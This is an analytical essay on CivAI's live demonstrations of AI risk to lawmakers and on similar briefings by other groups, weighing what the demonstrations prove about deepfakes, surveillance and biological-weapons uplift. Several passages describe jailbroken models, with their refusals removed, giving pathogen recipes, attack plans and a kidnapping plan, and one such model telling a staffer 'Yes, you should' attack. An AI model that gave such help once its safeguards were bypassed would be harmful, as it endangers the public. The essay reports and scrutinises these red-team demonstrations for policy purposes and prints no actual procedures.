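# Lucas Hansen's case for live demonstrations of AI risk

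## Lucas Hansen, CivAI and the argument for demonstrations

Lucas Hansen is a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who co-founded the Civic AI Security Program (CivAI) with Siddharth Hiregowdara in 2023. CivAI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that uses live demonstrations of AI software to teach people what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it can cause. CivAI's premise is that lawmakers, officials and the public learn more from seeing and using such software than from papers and speeches about it.

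That premise is a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an activity should produce its intended result. In CivAI's case, demonstrations should help people understand AI better, and that understanding should lead to better decisions. Each step needs its own evidence, because an audience could find a demonstration gripping and learn nothing accurate from it, or learn a good deal and then do nothing.

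### Hansen's background and CivAI's work

Before CivAI, Hansen co-founded Qualia, a real estate software company, where Hiregowdara worked in product management and engineering. Both had long expected AI to matter, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 persuaded them that it would matter soon. In *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, a May 2025 Pluribus News article, Hansen called the release "a wake-up call" and recalled thinking that the effects would show within a couple of years.

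In February 2024, CivAI joined a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups around the AI Safety Institute, a new body at NIST, the US standards agency. CivAI's announcement, *AI Safety Institute Consortium* (2024), gave its first stated mission, which was to equip state and local governments to protect themselves and their constituents against AI security risks. By May 2024, CivAI was telling job applicants that it educated the public at large.

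CivAI has at most ten employees. It puts some demonstrations online for anyone to try, and since 2023 it has given more than 100 briefings to civil society groups and government bodies. Audiences have included NIST staff, a multistate working group of lawmakers, police in the Washington area and AARP, the association for older Americans. CivAI also shows policymakers private demonstrations of more dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons and mass surveillance.

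Hansen's present role is unclear. On 2 December 2026, CivAI's leadership page listed Hiregowdara as chief executive, Elliot Lewis as chief of staff and Andrew Yoon as head of research. It did not list Hansen, and CivAI gave no reason. As a founder, he may still be involved without a management title. His unclear role makes attribution harder, because CivAI publishes much of the case for demonstrations in its own name, and Hansen, Hiregowdara or a colleague could have written any given sentence on its website.

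### The four claims

A live demonstration is a working AI system run in front of an audience to show what it can do. It is personalised if it uses the viewer's own face, voice, name or public data, and hands-on if the viewer operates the system. A demonstration can be one without the other. When Hansen visited Scripps News in August 2024, he used one LinkedIn photograph and thirty seconds of speech to make deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a real person) of the correspondent Liz Landers. That demonstration was personalised but not hands-on, because Hansen operated the system. StaySafeOnline, a cybersecurity advice site, carries a CivAI simulation in which the visitor picks a public figure and the software writes a fraudulent email tailored to that person. The visitor operates this simulation, but it isn't personalised because the email targets someone else.

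The difference matters because CivAI's case bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

1. Concrete evidence teaches more than abstract warning, that is, more than speech or writing about danger that shows no system at work.
2. A threat aimed at oneself teaches more than a threat aimed at others.
3. Using a system convinces more than hearing about it.
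4. People who understand AI make better decisions.

Hansen explained the work to Scripps News in August 2024, to Pluribus News in May 2025 and to Gross (2025) in August 2025, for *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*. Of the four claims, he comes closest to stating the one about concrete evidence. Scripps News paraphrased him as saying that for most people a technology like AI can feel distant and theoretical. That describes the problem but doesn't compare demonstrations with abstract discussion. CivAI makes that comparison when it writes that it makes interactive software "instead of research papers and abstract discussion" to give people "a deep, intuitive sense of what AI can do". It also promises "gut-level understanding" on its home page.

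A gut-level sense of a danger isn't necessarily accurate. A demonstration proves that a system can do something at least once, in conditions the presenter chose. Viewers learn little from it about how often the same thing happens elsewhere, or about uplift, which is how much the system raises a person's ability to do harm compared with the other tools available. A dull report can cover both. So "teaches more" might mean that people believe in the danger more strongly or that their beliefs become more accurate, and a demonstration could easily strengthen beliefs without making them more accurate.

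Hansen does not make the claim about threats aimed at oneself in any of the three interviews, and CivAI does not include it in its account of its mission. The closest statement came from Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, who used CivAI's software to give the demonstration to election officials in the state's 15 counties. He told Pluribus News, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." Hansen's practice suggests that he agrees, since he chose to imitate Landers in front of her when imitating any celebrity would have been enough.

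Personalised demonstrations may persuade people for more than one reason, though. Moore's remark suggests an emotional reason, which is that people find it harder to dismiss a danger that affects them personally. Personalised demonstrations may also be more credible. Landers knows her own voice better than anyone, so she can best judge how good the copy is, and she knows that she never spoke the words. If credibility is the main reason, a clone of a close colleague should persuade viewers nearly as well as a clone of themselves, but if emotion is, the colleague's clone should be less persuasive. Demonstrations that target only the viewer cannot distinguish between these explanations.

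CivAI calls its demonstrations a new kind of evidence, "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Hansen himself says nothing so strong in the three interviews. Senator Bernie Sanders, who filmed himself questioning the chatbot Claude, expressed a similar idea about hands-on use. He told NOTUS that nobody can understand the subject without getting "a sense of what the technology is about".

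"Incontrovertible" is too strong. Trying a tool oneself removes the suspicion that somebody edited the video, but the tool's designers still limit what the visitor can do. The claim also fits the gravest risks poorly. In August 2025 Hansen showed Gross how a jailbroken model, one whose built-in refusals someone has bypassed, would help a person recreate a dangerous virus. Hansen typed the prompts, and CivAI keeps that demonstration from the public. The secrecy is sensible, but it means that most people cannot explore the most serious danger firsthand and have to rely on a presenter or on a reporter who watched a demonstration. Other hosts have gone further with a closed audience. At a House Homeland Security Committee (2026) briefing in April, members of Congress tried jailbroken models themselves.

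The remaining claim is about decisions, and everything else depends on it. By May 2024 CivAI was describing its goal as a world in which people grasp AI's abilities "and make better decisions because of it". A year later Hiregowdara gave Pluribus News a more modest version, hoping that whatever lawmakers did would reflect the present state of the technology "rather than some outdated impression of it". Better-informed decisions are not always better ones, and Hiregowdara did not claim that they were.

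The word "decisions" also covers very different acts. Hansen told Scripps News that people looking at content "have to know that maybe that isn't real", and should ideally be able to spot some of the signs. That applies to a voter deciding whether to trust a headline. According to CivAI's *Press* page, Hiregowdara described what society needs in May 2024 as a "societal immune response", which seems to reflect a similar idea, that exposure now builds resistance later. A legislator deciding whether to make developers pay for damage has to weigh costs, enforcement and rival interests, none of which a deepfake can show. Understanding can also lead some people to make worse decisions. Hansen said he kept the virus demonstration private to avoid inspiring anyone to copy it.

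### Why warnings might fail, and what an attack would change

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained at a Federal Reserve conference that the world was "not taking us seriously" about AI and biological threats. "We continue to like, flash the warning lights on this," he said, adding that he did not know what else to do. In the article by Gross that quotes these remarks, Hansen said that most Americans haven't noticed the issue.

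CivAI would explain Altman's complaint by saying that a warning of this sort gives listeners nothing to picture or check. A sentence about AI and engineered viruses sounds much the same whether it is true or hype, and people have heard plenty of technology hype. But the complaint has at least two other possible explanations. Listeners may doubt Altman because he sells the product he is warning about, and calling it dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Or they may believe every word and still not want to pay for precautions. A demonstration should help people who cannot picture the danger, and also doubters, because they no longer have to take anyone's word for it. It offers very little to a government that understands the problem and has decided that acting is too expensive. Altman's remark is one executive's impression, and it does not show which kind of audience he was facing.

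Hansen seems to think that governments, at least, may be in the last position. Neil Sahota, who advises the United Nations on AI, told Gross that it might take a real biological attack, with pain "on a massive scale", before governments got serious about regulation. Gross paraphrases Hansen as agreeing, and quotes him directly on a related point. Hansen expects "a lot of copycats" after the first such attack, just as past public shootings have served as a precedent for people who want to cause indiscriminate harm.

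This is an uncomfortable view for the co-founder of an organisation that briefs governments in advance, because if only a catastrophe moves them, a briefing will not. Hansen did not say how he reconciles the two. One answer is that Sahota said only that this "may" be so, which leaves room for governments to act sooner. When the harm is large, even a small increase in the chance that they do is worth some effort. Hansen's own prediction strengthens this answer, because if the first attack also shows other attackers what to do, waiting for it risks further attacks.

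Demonstrations may also help after a disaster has happened. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the COVID pandemic as signs that governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but eager to react to them, perhaps too strongly. If so, laws will come in a rush after a disaster, and their quality will depend on what officials already understand. Demonstrations would then improve the response, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a count of bills passed in the session after a demonstration. Some audiences can also act without waiting for a legislature. A county election office, for example, can change how it confirms a phone call the week after a briefing.

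The record on deepfakes also suggests that legislators don't generally need "a real attack" before they act. Pluribus News reported that by May 2025, 25 states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections, more than half of states had acted on intimate deepfakes, and President Trump had just signed a federal law against non-consensual intimate images. These laws followed fake kidnappings, hoaxes and abused images that harmed real people, but no large-scale disaster. This gives some support to the idea that legislators respond to events, but not to the idea that the events have to be catastrophic. Biological risk may be harder because it offers few small incidents to learn from, which is why demonstrations are most needed there.

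### Education or advocacy

In May 2025 Pluribus News reported that Hansen and Hiregowdara did not pitch lawmakers on specific policies and wanted only to provide a "foundational education". By October 2024 CivAI generally supported bipartisan regulation but took no position on particular bills.

CivAI's position has since become more definite. In October 2025 Hansen wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* about "chatbot psychosis", the delusions that some people develop in long exchanges with a chatbot. He argued that AI companies should be liable for harm from their products when they fail to take adequate precautions. CivAI's home page advertises a *Journal* piece on this subject as "our op-ed", so the position is the organisation's as well as his. In March 2026 CivAI's logo appeared on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)*, a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, beside those of trade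 unions, religious groups and campaigns such as Pause AI.

A defender of CivAI can point out that the May 2025 promise was about what happens in front of lawmakers, so an opinion article doesn't break it. Teachers and doctors hold political views and still teach and treat people honestly. A demonstration also protects the audience better than a lecture would, because software that copies a legislator's voice in half a minute does so whatever the presenter thinks about liability. Even a legislator who opposes all regulation has learned something true. CivAI was also open about its leanings. Its mission statement, in the same passage that speaks of better decisions, says it wants a world that "holds AI developers responsible" for the harm they cause others and that finds uses for AI that transform lives for the better.

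That passage is also the best evidence for the other side. If a better decision is by definition one that makes developers responsible, the lesson's conclusion is set in advance and the audience is not entirely free to reach its own. A presenter can encourage support for regulation without mentioning a bill. In May 2025, while dozens of AI bills were before the California legislature, CivAI showed legislative staff in Sacramento phishing emails, compromising deepfakes and false news stories at an event co-sponsored by the advocacy group Common Cause California. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who had let CivAI use his likeness in the presentation, told Pluribus News that it showed regulation "falling far behind" the technology. Every item may have been genuine, but the selection still pushed viewers in one direction, because an hour of fraud and disinformation leaves out the tools' benefits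 and the drawbacks of regulating them.

The objection about selection is the stronger of the two, although it does not make the demonstrations false or the briefings dishonest. "We pitch no specific policies" can still accurately describe a CivAI briefing, but it has not been true of CivAI as a whole since October 2025. A legislator deciding how much weight to give a demonstration would want to know beforehand which policies its makers favour.

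## How audiences responded to CivAI's demonstrations

At a demonstration for legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025, CivAI took information about a person from the web, for instance from a LinkedIn profile, and fed it to publicly available AI tools, according to Pluribus News. The employers and past jobs listed in such a profile help a fraudster write a convincing email. AI tools can also use photographs of the person to fake a compromising image, use a recorded speech to imitate their voice, and write a false news story about them. CivAI's press page includes one of its invented headlines, which the Boston broadcaster GBH quoted in May 2024: "Massachusetts Aide Fired for Leaking Sensitive Data to China".

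In Sacramento, CivAI cloned the voice and image of Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a technology entrepreneur who sits on the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lowenthal called the clones "strikingly accurate" and the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers". In the part about elections, the software wrote false news stories and tweets that could keep people from voting by saying that polling stations had closed because of threats.

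Lowenthal is a good judge of the likeness, but his praise is little evidence of how the audience responded. He already worked on technology policy and had volunteered for the demonstration, so he may have believed most of what it showed beforehand. Pluribus News quotes none of the staff who watched. The demonstration also wasn't strictly personalised for them, because it used a politician's face and voice rather than their own. The Sacramento demonstration therefore provides no evidence that people learn more from a threat to themselves than from a threat to somebody else.

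In Arizona, Michael Moore described the effect of copying the viewer: "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." He trained the state's county election officials and gave the demonstration to three or four other states' offices. He told Pluribus News that a lot more people say they "really get it now". Moore doesn't work for CivAI, and he kept using the tool, so his opinion deserves more weight than a compliment after a single event. His statement implies a comparison with ordinary training, but he gave no numbers. A better test would be whether a county clerk who gets a call in the secretary of state's voice hangs up and calls back on a known number. Pluribus News mentions no such test.

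CivAI has also testified in Texas. Pluribus News reports that it testified to the House select committee on artificial intelligence, while CivAI's press page lists testimony to the Texas Senate in September 2024. CivAI may have appeared before both. Neither source describes how the members reacted.

### The public tools and the surveillance demonstration

CivAI's online tools could reach far more people than its briefings do. The Deepfake Sandbox, released in July 2024, lets visitors make a fake image of themselves in about five seconds, so it is personalised and hands-on. In *We Need to Talk*, a voice game from August 2025, players speak aloud to try to persuade AI characters in a series of difficult situations. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, showed the game at a Vatican meeting that September.

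CivAI's phishing simulation writes a fake email to a celebrity. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *AI and the Future of Phishing* explains that the software first searches public information about the target for weaknesses to exploit, and that the visitor can then reply to the email or click its link to see where it leads.

CivAI's *How Far Will AI Go?* is a harmless counterpart to the private biological demonstration. Visitors pick a topic, such as hiding an affair with a coworker, and a model writes step-by-step instructions. CivAI chose topics that are unethical "but not meaningfully dangerous or illegal". That is responsible, but it limits what visitors can learn. AI companies train their models to refuse requests about weapons much more firmly than requests about adultery, so a model's willingness to help hide an affair is weak evidence that it would help with a weapon.

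CivAI has published no usage figures for these tools and no surveys of what people believed before and after using them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people have visited the Deepfake Sandbox or whether they came away any better at handling fakes. CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings, but that count measures its own activity, not how audiences responded. A basic survey would need only a few questions before the tool opens, the same questions afterwards, and an email a month later.

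CivAI has also been showing lawmakers how AI can be used for surveillance. According to CivAI's press page, this work features in a POLITICO story of 1 September 2026 headlined "Own a gun? Go to church? Do yoga? AI can find out in seconds." Don Bell, policy counsel at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described a similar demonstration to The Center Square, which did not name the other organisations involved. The groups spent two weeks building an AI model and bought a couple of subscriptions from data brokers, companies that sell personal information. A user could ask for a particular person at an abortion clinic or a gun range, and within seconds the system returned that person's home address, workplace, children's names and financial details. It could also map everyone in the area who had travelled to a given building.

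Surveillance suits a live demonstration unusually well. Data brokers have sold personal information for years, but the labour of sorting through it protected most people. AI removes that labour, as viewers can see when a profile appears in seconds. The profile itself is also most of the harm, as is the cloned voice in a deepfake demonstration. In a demonstration about biological weapons, the text on the screen is an early step in a long process, and most of the difficulty comes later.

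### The biological demonstration in Washington

In January 2026, TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* reported on an app that Hansen had built and shown to the reporter in late 2025. In the app, two popular AI models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave what appeared to be detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens and would clarify any step at the click of a button. Newer versions had already surpassed both models. CivAI had shown the app privately about two dozen times in Washington, to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees.

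Hiregowdara told TIME about one of these meetings, with a congressional office's senior national security and intelligence staff. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists from a major AI company had told the same staff that guardrails prevented models from producing instructions for biological threats. CivAI then showed them a model doing it. "They were shocked," Hiregowdara said.

If the meeting went as he described, the demonstration showed the staff that guardrails can fail, which a paper would have struggled to do. One answer from a model is enough to disprove the claim that guardrails prevent answers of that kind. Even if the recipe wouldn't work, the guardrails should have stopped the model from attempting it. The staff could see this without any knowledge of biology.

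Hiregowdara is the only source for this story, and TIME names neither the office nor the company. It also isn't clear which models the lobbyists meant. Companies had tightened the safeguards on their latest models, so a lobbyist could have been right about those while CivAI was right about the older ones. But CivAI's point did not depend entirely on obsolete models, since the jailbroken model Hansen had shown Gross was the much more recent Claude 4.0 Sonnet.

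The staff may also have drawn the larger conclusion that an amateur with a chatbot could now make a weapon, but it is much less clear that the demonstration supported this. The TIME reporter, who is not a biologist, could not tell whether the instructions would have worked. Google said it had been unable to review the research and so "cannot verify its accuracy", and that an expert in such weapons should assess the prompts and responses. Anthropic had run what it calls uplift trials, in which independent experts judge how far a model could help a novice create a dangerous pathogen, and by its measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the threshold for danger. Hiregowdara replied that CivAI had shown the models' outputs to independent biologists and virologists, who found the steps "by and large correct".

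TIME does not name these experts or describe how they worked, and CivAI has a good reason not to publish the outputs. A government laboratory or a biosecurity institute could review the material confidentially and publish only its conclusion, which would be more credible than an assessment that CivAI arranged and reported itself.

Other researchers' findings make CivAI's account of the outputs plausible. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* examined three models from 2024, including an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that they gave accurate instructions. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has shared similarly alarming answers from leading chatbots, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. So the experts' verdict is probably about right. But Anthropic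 could still be right about the threshold even if the models' answers are largely correct, because an answer can be correct without providing uplift.

### Correct instructions and uplift

Researchers measure uplift by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet, setting both groups the same task, and comparing how many succeed. A demonstration has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. Hansen told Gross that scientific journals already contain plenty of information about viruses such as polio, and that AI saves people the work of finding it and piecing it together. How much this helps depends on how far a determined person would have got without AI.

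A procedure that is "by and large correct" can also fail often. If it has twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the user cannot spot mistakes, it works only about 36% of the time. An experienced virologist would notice and fix many errors that a novice would probably miss, so the same text could be far more useful to the virologist.

Some laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't get from text and usually learn at the bench from more experienced colleagues. Hiregowdara told TIME that it is a misconception to think AI lacks this knowledge, and that the models offer "tips and tricks". He has some support from a 2025 test, described in TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, which used laboratory problems that a web search wouldn't solve. Almost every model beat virologists with doctorates, even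 in the virologists' own specialities. Despite the words "in the Lab" in the headline, though, this was a written test. RAND goes further, arguing that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

Trials with people show a large gap between written work and laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices written biology problems with and without access to language models. Those with access were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They still did worse than the models working alone, so they weren't making full use of the help.

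Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well, and switched off the models' safety filters. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than the models.

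This trial is directly relevant to the app that TIME saw on Hansen's laptop, because the trial's models, which included Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, were newer than the app's. If those models gave novices no measurable advantage in the lab, Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably gave them little, and Anthropic's judgment about the threshold looks reasonable for novices. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much stronger.

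Trained biologists may gain more than novices. In Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctoral-level training scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning a catastrophic biological scenario when they had the model, and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This was again a test on paper, and no one appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists whose real-world use of its models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

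Physical work remains an obstacle for all of them. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that AI "can't get around the fact" that some steps need physical checking. A laptop demonstration leaves out the physical work, which is where novices in the laboratory trial mostly failed.

### CivAI's estimate of who could recreate a virus

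CivAI told Gross in August 2025 that about 30,000 people worldwide could have recreated a virus like polio in 2022 with publicly available tools and resources. It said that AI had raised this number to 200,000 and predicted that the number would reach 1.5 million in 2028.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that many malicious but otherwise average people will gain an easy way to kill millions, and that "sooner or later one of them will do it". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the passage and comments that such warnings rest on limited evidence. The number of capable people is the right quantity to ask about, because Amodei's argument is urgent if that number is growing nearly sevenfold every three years, but there is more time if it has barely moved.

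But Gross gives no method for the estimate, and CivAI does not appear to have published one. By these figures, the number doubled about every 13 months between 2022 and 2025, and the projection for 2028 has it growing slightly faster. The projection looks like an extrapolation from the first two figures, so it would be no more reliable than they are.

It is also unclear whether "capable" means succeeding at the first attempt or after a year of full-time effort. Hansen told Gross that the work would still take many difficult steps, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials. The 200,000 therefore presumably includes people who have the knowledge but not the means.

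The largest uncertainty is uplift, or how many more people AI would make capable. Suppose, for illustration, that two million people have some biology training but fall just short of the necessary skill. For the total to rise from 30,000 to 200,000, AI would have to give 8.5% of them that skill. At 2%, the total would be 70,000. No published trial has measured this percentage, and it can't be estimated from the laboratory trial with novices, because most of the newly capable people would presumably have some training already.

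Other groups have tried to estimate biological risk in ways that outsiders can examine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and on how particular AI abilities and safeguards would change it. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* breaks the problem into separate abilities, such as coaching someone through laboratory work or helping to plan an attack, and combines several sources of evidence on each. These are still judgments about rare events and could be badly wrong, but a critic can see which assumption to dispute. A critic can't do that with CivAI's figure, and until CivAI publishes a method, a legislator should treat the number as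 a guess. An increase is plausible, since AI has clearly made the written part easier, but there is no good evidence for its size.

### What the reactions are worth as evidence

Everyone who reported a favourable reaction had some reason to think well of the demonstrations. Lowenthal took part in one, Moore had chosen the tool for his own training sessions, and Hiregowdara was describing his own organisation's meeting. The word "alarm" came from TIME's headline. The accounts may still be accurate, but a staff member who was unmoved by a briefing would be unlikely to appear in any of them.

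Even allowing for that, the reports show that busy offices gave CivAI their time and that some people were surprised by what they saw. If Hiregowdara's account is accurate, at least one group of staff also gave up a false belief about guardrails. One sign of influence beyond the demonstrations themselves is that a California lawmaker cited CivAI's deepfake demonstration in a *New York Times* article in May 2025, according to CivAI's press page.

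No one has reported going back to an audience months later, so it is unknown whether these responses lasted. Legislators' votes would be hard to interpret even with good records. Governor Gavin Newsom signed at least 17 bills on generative AI in 2024, before the Sacramento event, so a California legislator who supported another one in 2025 may just have been voting as before.

No one compared the demonstrations with a good briefing. A biologist the congressional staff trusted could have given them the same facts by handing them a printed transcript of a model's answer and explaining that the guardrails had failed, and they might have been just as shocked. To find out whether the live software adds anything, CivAI could give half of its next two dozen offices the transcript and the other half the app, then ask both groups the same questions three months later.

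## Demonstrations and briefings by other campaigns

Other groups have tried to convince politicians that AI is dangerous, some with working software and some with little more than an explanation. Compliments from their audiences are no more reliable than those from CivAI's audiences. Politicians' later actions are a better measure, because a bill, a hearing or a signature leaves a public record and usually takes some effort or political risk.

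### Test tubes at the White House

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to the White House grounds to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. He carried a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and that a chatbot had provided the recipe.

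Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had prepared the tubes. According to MIT Media Lab, he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave him accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. He packed the unassembled pieces into a box, and a colleague, evidently Casagrande, took it to the meeting.

The box showed that a person had obtained the materials, which text on a laptop can't show. But Esvelt is an expert who knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, so the box gave little evidence about how much AI would help anyone less skilled.

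President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, and part of it dealt with biological risks, including the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. MIT Media Lab's account does not mention the order, and the timing alone can't show that the box led to it. The meeting was about biological risks, so the officials who attended were probably already working on the subject. Testimony from someone who drafted the provisions would be much better evidence. Any effect the box had through the order was short-lived, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

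### The exhibition of February 2025

On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for AI safety laws, brought researchers from 14 universities to a House office building to demonstrate AI's dangers. According to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), congressional staffers and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, tried tools that designed new viruses, made audio deepfakes and misrepresented drone deployments.

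Two of the exhibits came from MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes a system that collected details about businesses from sites such as Google and Yelp, then phoned them and held conversations in a synthetic voice. Visitors could listen to recorded calls to businesses that had volunteered and, when feasible, a live call. MAIA warned that the same system could flood congressional offices with calls from fake constituents, a threat that the staffers who answer those phones could easily picture. MAIA used the other exhibit, on AI deception, to argue for mandatory outside audits of advanced models.

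Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, said he was confident that the exhibition would "help motivate Congress to pass legislation". Nineteen months later, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress had "so far done little to rein in the AI industry". The federal law against non-consensual intimate images did pass in 2025, but the Senate had approved it 11 days before the exhibition.

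The center named only one member of Congress, Foster, who had supported the event. It did not list the staffers who came, so outsiders cannot check whether their offices later acted differently from offices that sent no one.

### Lawmakers at the keyboard

On 22 April 2026 the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) set up jailbroken models on Capitol Hill and let members of Congress question them. NCITE, which is run by the University of Nebraska at Omaha and funded by the Department of Homeland Security, studies how terrorists use new technology. NCITE (2026) reports that members and students typed in scenarios involving attacks and explosives, and that the models answered in detail.

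NCITE also gave reporters a comparison of two models, one with safeguards and one without, which its researchers had asked to plan an attack on that summer's celebrations of America's 250th anniversary in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, and the other gave step-by-step instructions, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), which reprints a Politico report. This is better than a demonstration with one model because it shows what the safeguards do, though it doesn't show whether the plan was any good.

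The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model for a way to kidnap one of his colleagues. He said it answered "in under three seconds", with suggestions about where to look. Gabe Evans of Colorado told Politico that the models also answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb. Garbarino was unusually well placed to assess his answer, since he knows where members of Congress spend their time, but few members could have assessed the answer about the bomb. The main obstacle to making a bomb is getting nuclear material, which governments guard closely, rather than finding instructions.

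Andy Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were, in his words, "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". He could have learned this just as accurately from a one-page memo, but he might not have read it.

The committee then invited NCITE back. According to NCITE (2026), lawmakers had been "so shocked and impressed" that they wanted demonstrations for the whole of Congress. NCITE says the April session was for the 33-member committee, while Politico says it was for all House members. The second event, on 1 September, lasted all day and marked 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Six researchers and eight students ran seven laptop stations that showed visitors how the models might radicalise a user, propose targets, write propaganda or predict the outcome of an attack.

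At one laptop, a staffer asked a model how to plan a terrorist attack and received step-by-step instructions. When the staffer then typed, "Should I do this?", the model replied, "Yes, you should." One of the three staffers watching, who worked for a Louisiana member, called it "a real wake-up call".

The reply was memorable, but it is easy to misread as a machine encouraging murder. A more likely explanation is that a model altered to stop refusing also tends to agree with whatever the user seems to want. The staffer asked only once, and the same model might have answered differently the next time.

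Pedro Allende, the department's under secretary for science and technology, compared the event with "a briefing or a piece of paper" and said that typing in the attack oneself and seeing the answer was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". This is the clearest statement of the claim about hands-on use, and it includes the comparison with paper that Hansen leaves out of his interviews. But this was Allende's opinion, and his department funds NCITE.

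Representative Don Bacon's experience gives the view some support. He had not heard of models with their refusals removed until he attended, and he went on to discuss defences against them with the researchers. However, he might have learned about these models from a conversation with the same students, without a demonstration.

### What Congress did after the NCITE sessions

The repeat invitation is the clearest result of the April session. It took the committee time and effort, so it means more than a compliment. But it was a request for another demonstration, and there is much less evidence of influence on policy.

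Ogles chaired a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 4 June, six weeks after he saw the models. Near the end, he asked about the threat from jailbroken models and remarked that anyone with a little know-how could put one on a laptop in "seven, 10 minutes", according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). Sandra Joyce of Google replied that criminals advertise jailbroken bots for as little as $99 a month, and that some of the advertisements are frauds.

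The question may well have come from what Ogles saw in April. But nobody at the hearing mentioned NCITE, and most of the discussion was about Chinese models, software flaws and Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding such flaws. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said he was glad that Mythos had scared some people in the administration into taking AI safety seriously. He had heard from large financial institutions that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities they had not known about.

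Anthropic had also shown Mythos to the committee, as Garbarino says in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). In Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026), he recalls that Anthropic told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty accounts, and that the model did so. The article also attributes the kidnapping plan to Anthropic's demonstration, although Garbarino had described such a plan after NCITE's session in April. If a journalist can confuse the two demonstrations, it will be hard to separate their effects on the committee.

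Six days before NCITE arrived, at a roundtable described in the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members had already voiced fears about chatbots handling government data, fake pornographic images and AI systems refusing military orders. Two months after the April session, Garbarino estimated in an interview that 95% of his colleagues still didn't understand what was going on. His figure was a guess, but it doesn't suggest that the lesson had spread far beyond the people who attended.

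Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the most relevant bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Lieu argues in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, but does not connect the bill to a demonstration.

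The bill's content also makes NCITE an unlikely source. NCITE showed the danger of downloaded copies of models, which a company can't switch off the way it can a model running on its own servers. A bill inspired by the April session would more likely deal with the distribution of downloadable models.

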